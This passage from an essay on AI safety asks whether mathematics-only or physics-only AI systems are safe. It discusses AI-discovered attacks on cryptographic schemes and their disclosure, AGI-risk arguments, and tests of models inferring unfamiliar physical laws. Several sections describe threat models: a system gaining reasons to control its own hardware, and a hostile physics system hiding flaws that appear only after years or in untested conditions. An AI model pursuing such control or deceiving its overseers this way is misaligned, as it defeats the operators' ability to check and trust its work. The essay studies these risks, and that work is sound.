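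Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and published it in July, and the disclosure went smoothly. Disclosure of the November papers went worse, though their results were less urgent. Anthropic shared them with several cryptographers on 16 November, and word spread. Ten days later *Nature* ran a story speculating about a devastating breakthrough. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) reports that on 29 November an Anthropic engineer posted a link to CIRG's new website without explaining it. The Australian Computer Society reports that Elon Musk repeated a false rumour that AI researchers had broken RSA-2048, the version of RSA with 2,048-bit keys.

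Aaronson (2026) describes in *Now It Can Be Told* how even the paper's title leaked. Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency executive, published a hash (a digital fingerprint) of the title to prove that he knew it without revealing it. Michael DeBono then used AI models to guess plausible titles until one matched the hash.

Several experts blamed the secrecy for the panic. Aaronson couldn't see why Anthropic hadn't released the paper once the rumours started, since it threatened no current system, and Toby Murray of the University of Melbourne said much the same. Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had received a draft, asked why it was left to people like him to reassure the public that cryptocurrencies were safe. In Anthropic's defence, the delay was only two weeks and gave independent cryptographers time to estimate the resources the attack would need. But Anthropic could have announced early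 that no deployed code was affected and withheld the details until the reviewers had finished.

A practical attack on a widely used code would be a much harder case. ACS reports that around two-thirds of the traffic on Cloudflare's network has post-quantum encryption. Publishing the attack would tell every criminal how to read data encrypted with the broken code, and replacing the code would take years. Keeping the attack secret would leave users exposed to anyone else who found it and give its discoverer an extraordinary power to spy. Anthropic raises this problem in its July post and says addressing it will require academia, government and industry.

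Governments have kept some cryptographic results secret and published others. GCHQ kept Cocks's code secret for 24 years. In 2022 MATZOV, an Israeli military unit, found improved attacks on Kyber and Dilithium, the schemes that became ML-KEM and ML-DSA. It published them in *Improved Dual Lattice Attack* (MATZOV, 2022) after consulting NIST for several months. The attacks lowered the estimated security of both schemes below the level NIST required, but did not make either practical to break.

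A finder could also prove that an attack exists without revealing how it works. For RSA-2048, publishing the factors of a well-known unfactored number of that size would be enough, since anyone could check them by multiplying. Users would know that they had to switch to another scheme, but rivals would also know that an attack existed and might find it quickly. A separate team attacked HAWK with a different mathematical method using GPT-5.6, a model from OpenAI, so Anthropic could not have counted on being the only one to know that the scheme was weak.

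### Could a strict mathematics-only system have done this?

General-purpose models produced all of Anthropic's results. Mythos Preview read published research on cryptography and ran experiments in Python and Sage, a program for mathematical calculation. A system that had learned only mathematics wouldn't know that codes exist, so it couldn't have chosen HAWK as a target.

Earlier research had already reduced the attack on the HAWK signature scheme to finding a symmetry of a lattice. An operator could have chosen that problem and given it to a prover without mentioning signatures or keys, and the answer would have been easy to check. A strong enough mathematics-only system could therefore have found the central idea without knowing its use, though no such system has yet done anything comparable.

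An operator would find it harder to ask a prover for the November algorithm. Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy* reports that Anthropic published Lean versions of the main claims, so a prover could at least parse the statements. But somebody wrote those statements when the algorithm already existed. Without it, an operator would have had to suspect that a quasi-polynomial method was possible, then define a quantum computer and its running time precisely enough for Lean.

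The AES attack seems the least suitable for a strict prover. It came from days of trying and rejecting ways to save work, and judging its value means comparing how much computation two complicated procedures need. An operator could specify AES exactly, since it is only a list of operations on bits, but would need to know much more about cryptanalysis to specify an acceptable improvement.

Operators with no interest in codes could also release something dangerous by accident. In 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke SIKE, another candidate in NIST's contest, in about an hour on an ordinary computer. They relied on a theorem about elliptic curves that Ernst Kani published in 1997. No reviewer in 1997 could have flagged the theorem as a threat to SIKE, because the method behind SIKE dates from 2011.

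## Does physics belong with mathematics among the subjects treated as safe?

The lattice algorithm of November 2026 is a mathematical result about a machine that only quantum physics makes possible. Proposals for safe AI also tend to group the two subjects, as Hubinger does in STEM AI. This makes sense if the main danger is a system that understands people. Physics is abstract and exact, and learning it doesn't teach a system about opinions it could exploit. Kumar and Garrabrant's argument about audits therefore applies to both subjects, since a system that knows only how particles and fields behave can't tailor its designs to please an auditor.

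But physics also describes the chips and the power supply that the system runs on, and people have built weapons with it.

### What a system could work out about its surroundings

A physics textbook contains a lot of information about the planet where it was written. It gives the acceleration of a falling object as 9.81 metres per second squared, and it may mention that the metre was originally defined as one ten-millionth of the distance from the North Pole to the equator. That definition implies that the planet has a circumference of about 40,000 kilometres and a radius of about 6,370 kilometres. A system that also knows the gravitational constant can calculate the planet's mass as 9.81 × 6,370,000² ÷ (6.67 × 10⁻¹¹), or about 6 × 10²⁴ kilograms. By comparison, Mathlib's test for divisibility by 9 suggests only that the people who wrote it count in tens.

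This kind of knowledge supplies part of the world model that instrumental drives require. Rob Bensinger of MIRI points out in *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* (2023) that a system whose goal concerns only its own mind can still care about the physical world, because changes in its hardware would change its mind. It therefore has a reason to control the hardware. A prover whose goal was to keep a finished proof in memory would have the same reason, but could act on it only if it knew that its memory was physical.

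Yudkowsky has made the strongest claim about how much a system could learn from very little data. His story *That Alien Message* (2008) is set in a world where the average IQ is 140. Stars begin to flicker in a pattern of 4,194,304 bits that encodes a picture from another universe. More pictures follow, ten years apart, and people work out the physics of that universe, which has five dimensions. Yudkowsky concludes that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third video frame of a falling apple.

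He accepts that one bit of data can't, on average, eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. Ten ideal bits could therefore pick out one theory from about 1,000 equally likely ones. This is relevant even to a mathematics-only system, because mathematicians study many of the equations of physics for their own sake. Training a system on a library of 1,000 candidate equations wouldn't reveal which of them described its surroundings, but the system might not need much more data to identify them.

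The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, replies that most data is far from ideal. *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (titotal, 2023) considers two 100-gram apples half a metre apart. Their gravitational attraction, about 3 × 10⁻¹² newtons, would move each apple about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds. (titotal's own figure is about a tenth of that.) One pixel of a webcam image might cover a millimetre, and a gentle breeze pushes billions of times harder than this attraction. Averaging over many videos might not help, since each apple also changes the flow of air around the other. When Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between heavy balls in the 1790s, he needed a special balance in an enclosure that kept out draughts.

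titotal and Yudkowsky are partly discussing different claims. titotal takes Yudkowsky to mean that the superintelligence would give general relativity a fairly high probability, but Yudkowsky wrote only that it would be under consideration. Yudkowsky may well be right about that, but a theory wouldn't help a system do anything if it were only one of thousands under consideration.

A system trained on physics wouldn't have to work out physical laws from everyday observations such as falling apples, because it would have read about Cavendish's experiment and thousands of others. It would lack local facts, such as how its own memory is laid out and who operates it. It might predict that tightly packed memory cells can disturb each other, but it couldn't work out from physics alone which cells to read in order to change its own program.

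### Tests in worlds with different laws

Researchers have begun to test whether models can discover laws that they couldn't have read about. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) uses 22 simulated worlds with unusual forces. A model places particles in a world, observes their slightly noisy paths, and eventually submits a law and an explanation. To pass, the law must predict new paths with an error below 10%, and the explanation must score at least 90%. The best of 11 models passed in about half of the worlds. The models consistently failed in worlds with invisible particles or an extra dimension.

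Wiemann and colleagues told the models that the laws might differ from ours, which is a substantial hint. In the LessWrong thread *Minds that make optimal use of small amounts of sensory data*, a commenter who appears to be Yudkowsky called an early law-finding program that someone had offered as support for his claim "5% intelligence and 95% rigged demo". Another commenter objected that its developers had told it to look for conserved quantities.

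In *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) let models explore a simulated room with balls and boxes, without giving them any hints. In 14 of the 15 versions of the room, one law differed from ordinary physics. In one version, a force drove a red ball north, but pushing or throwing any object switched the force off for ten units of time. GPT-6 Astra found the altered law and supported it with experiments in 16.7% of its runs. The other 11 models never did.

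Astra's rate rose to 28.6% when Yang and colleagues gave it the task of finding a law and a clue about each room. The rate fell to 4.8% when they stopped Astra from building instruments, which fits titotal's point about purpose-built experiments. Raising the limit from 100 turns to 500 didn't help, because Astra usually stopped after about 40 either way.

These results are far from what Yudkowsky expects of a superintelligence, but they may soon be out of date. ARIA's *Stress-testing AI Scientists in parallel universes* (2026) tested models in five virtual worlds and found a sharp rise in ability over six months, though it varied a lot between subjects. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more realistic challenge, in which a system gets everything people knew before a historic breakthrough and has to make the breakthrough itself. Applied to general relativity,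 this would show whether a system could arrive at the theory from the data Einstein had, which is more useful to know than whether it could do so from three frames of an apple.

### Nuclear secrets

American law treats physics and mathematics very differently. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called Restricted Data, which covers information about nuclear weapons and the production of nuclear material unless the government has declassified it. Unlike other government secrets, which an official must classify, Restricted Data is secret as soon as it exists, even if the person who thought of it has never seen a government document. Lawyers therefore call it "born secret".

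In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, although its author had no access to classified documents. A judge blocked publication for several months. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so no appeal court ruled on whether the doctrine is constitutional. Read literally, the law would also cover weapons information that an AI system derived from ordinary textbooks.

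No branch of mathematics has this status. The closest parallel is encryption software, which US export rules classified as a munition until 1996.

AI developers have also listed nuclear weapons as a risk. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of 2025 sets a threshold for models that could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and early versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did the same. OpenAI's revised framework of April 2025, however, moved nuclear risk from the main categories to a list for further research. One reason to worry less about nuclear weapons than about codebreaking is that building a weapon takes nuclear materials as well as knowledge, and governments can control those materials but not access to the numbers a codebreaker needs to factor.

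### Bensinger's threshold

Bensinger thinks the danger begins when a system can reason about all the hard sciences roughly as well as people can. In MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), he calls such a system STEM-level AGI and argues roughly as follows:

1. People can do both astrophysics and category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics, although evolution selected them for neither. Both therefore come from one general ability.
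2. An AI system with this ability would probably soon surpass people in every science, and the sciences together are much more powerful than the sum of their separate effects, because a discovery in one leads to discoveries in others.
3. Most plans that achieve a very hard physical goal, such as running a copy of a human brain on a computer, involve gathering resources and removing threats. The danger therefore comes from the plan, whatever kind of mind produced it.

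The first step of Bensinger's argument suggests that a system that is really good at category theory would have the dangerous general ability. He also quotes Nate Soares, another MIRI researcher, who wrote in 2021 that good theorem proving was "a hair's breadth away from full AGI". But Bensinger observes that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, considers only sequences of board positions, and that reasoning about the physical universe involves different kinds of problems. A strict prover resembles AlphaGo in this respect, because it searches over formal statements.

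He adds that a system could be past his threshold and still be bad at physics because it hadn't studied the subject. If so, withholding physics from a system that already has the general ability protects people only until someone gives it material to learn from.

Soares was partly right, because the strongest provers are now general models. But GPT-6 Astra, which spent a day improving a verified compiler, failed to establish the altered law in five of six runs in the simulated rooms. Skill with formal statements evidently doesn't bring equal skill at investigating an unfamiliar world.

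### No proof checker for nature

Lean can check a derivation in physics, but not whether the theory behind it is true. Nineteenth-century astronomers used Newton's law of gravity to calculate how fast the pull of the other planets should rotate Mercury's orbit. The orbit actually rotates faster than that, by about 43 seconds of arc a century, or roughly a hundredth of a degree. Lean would still accept a formal version of a correct Newtonian calculation, because the mistake is in the law. *The Future of AI-assisted Physics* (2026) proposes using formal languages to verify results, but experiments would still have to test the assumptions.

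So far, AI results in theoretical physics mostly avoid this problem because they work out the consequences of existing theories. *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* (Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues, 2026) is about gluons, the particles that carry the force inside atomic nuclei. Physicists use a number called a scattering amplitude to calculate how likely a particular outcome of a collision is. Gluons spin in one of two senses, plus or minus, and physicists often assumed that, in the simplest approximation, the amplitude was zero if exactly one gluon was minus.

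Guevara and colleagues showed that the amplitude isn't zero for certain special momenta. They give a formula for one minus gluon that decays into any number of plus gluons. GPT-5.2 Pro conjectured the key formula, and an internal OpenAI model proved it. *Positive Singularities and Volumes in Scattering Amplitudes* (2026) credits their paper with confirming an earlier conjecture, and notes that the amplitude still vanishes for typical momenta. The special momenta involve complex numbers or a spacetime with two dimensions of time, so no particle collider could test the formula directly, and its correctness depends on the derivation, as with a theorem.

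A second example concerns cosmic strings, thin threads of energy that may have formed in the early universe. In *Solving an open problem in theoretical physics using AI-assisted discovery* (2026), Brenner, Cohen-Addad and Woodruff used Gemini Deep Think and a search program to find exact formulas for the gravitational waves that such strings would emit. Nobody has observed cosmic strings, and a correct formula doesn't make it more likely that they exist.

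Experiments could contradict a third result. Matthew Schwartz of Harvard directed Claude through a calculation of how debris spreads out after electrons and positrons collide, and physicists have measured that spread. But this was also a calculation within an established theory, and it didn't enable anyone to build anything new.

Current models are much less reliable when they have to make claims about a world they observe. Yang and colleagues used a room with ordinary physics as a control, and an AI judge rejected 36.1% of the reports on it because they claimed false laws or gave unsupported explanations. One DeepSeek model concluded that a grey tile had low friction after comparing how far a ball rolled, but the ball was already moving before each push. In the rooms with altered physics, Claude Opus 5 identified the right law in 16.7% of its runs but never had adequate evidence for it.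 Readers who didn't already know the law would have struggled to tell those reports from the wrong ones.

Physics is safer in one respect, because the need for experiments slows down anyone who wants to misuse a result. People could test the attack on HAWK in a few hours on one server. Someone with a design for a new material has to buy equipment, make samples and test them, and other people may notice. Similarly, a reader of *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* objected to Bensinger that an AI system couldn't go from digital influence to controlling physical systems without many rounds of trial and error.

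The delay is shortest where physicists already trust the theory. Engineers design antennas by computer because the equations of electromagnetism are reliable, and a better design might need only one final test. Automated laboratories would shorten the delay further. ARIA's experimental AI scientist currently operates only simulated instruments, but such work is meant to speed up real research.

Physics is less safe than mathematics if the system itself is hostile. Operators can accept a theorem from a hostile prover because the kernel checks the proof. They would have to judge a reactor design from a hostile physics system by its supporting arguments and by tests they devise themselves. The system could choose a flaw that appears only after ten years, or only in conditions that nobody tests, so operators would need to remain suspicious of a design even after it passed their tests.

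### Sorting the cases in between

One way to sort results is to ask whether they would still be correct if the universe obeyed different laws. Those that would are mathematics, whatever their authors call them. A proof checker alone could be enough to verify these results, but not the others. This test doesn't settle what else a result's owner would need before the result gave them any power.

| Result | Still correct under other laws? | What the owner still needs |
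|---|---|---|
| Proof that a fluid equation breaks down | Yes | A use for it |
| Gluon formula | Yes | A use for it |
| Quantum algorithm that breaks a code | Yes | A large quantum computer |
| Drag on a particular submarine | No | A model to test in water |
| Strength of a simulated alloy | No | A sample to test |

The Navier–Stokes equations describe the flow of fluids. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a prize for settling whether their solutions always stay smooth or can break down, for instance by reaching infinite speed. In 2025 a team that included Google DeepMind used neural networks to find new ways in which solutions to related equations can break down. No experiment with water could refute such a result, because the equations treat water as continuous and real water consists of molecules. But an engineer who adds the density and viscosity of seawater and the shape of a hull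 can use the same equations to predict the drag on a submarine, and that prediction depends on how seawater really behaves.

A quantum algorithm is a theorem about an idealised machine. If quantum mechanics were wrong, people might be unable to build the machine, but the algorithm would still take the same number of steps. *From Meta Idea to Advanced Mathematical Discovery* (2026) describes quantum algorithms that people and an AI system found together, and its title accordingly calls the work mathematical. Quantum algorithms are also the clearest case of mathematical results that could be dangerous.

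Simulations of materials belong with physics. The underlying equation is well established, but nobody can solve it exactly for a lump of metal, so programs use approximations that may fail for a new alloy. Even a proof that the program applied its approximations correctly wouldn't show that the alloy is strong.

Builders could apply the same test to training data, keeping the equations of physics, which mathematicians study anyway, and removing the measured numbers and the descriptions of experiments. The system could then work on the first three rows of the table without learning the mass of its planet or how a memory chip behaves. It would still have a list of candidate laws, so the builders would also have to keep it from making observations. Hubinger's STEM AI couldn't use this safeguard fully, because engineering requires the measured numbers.
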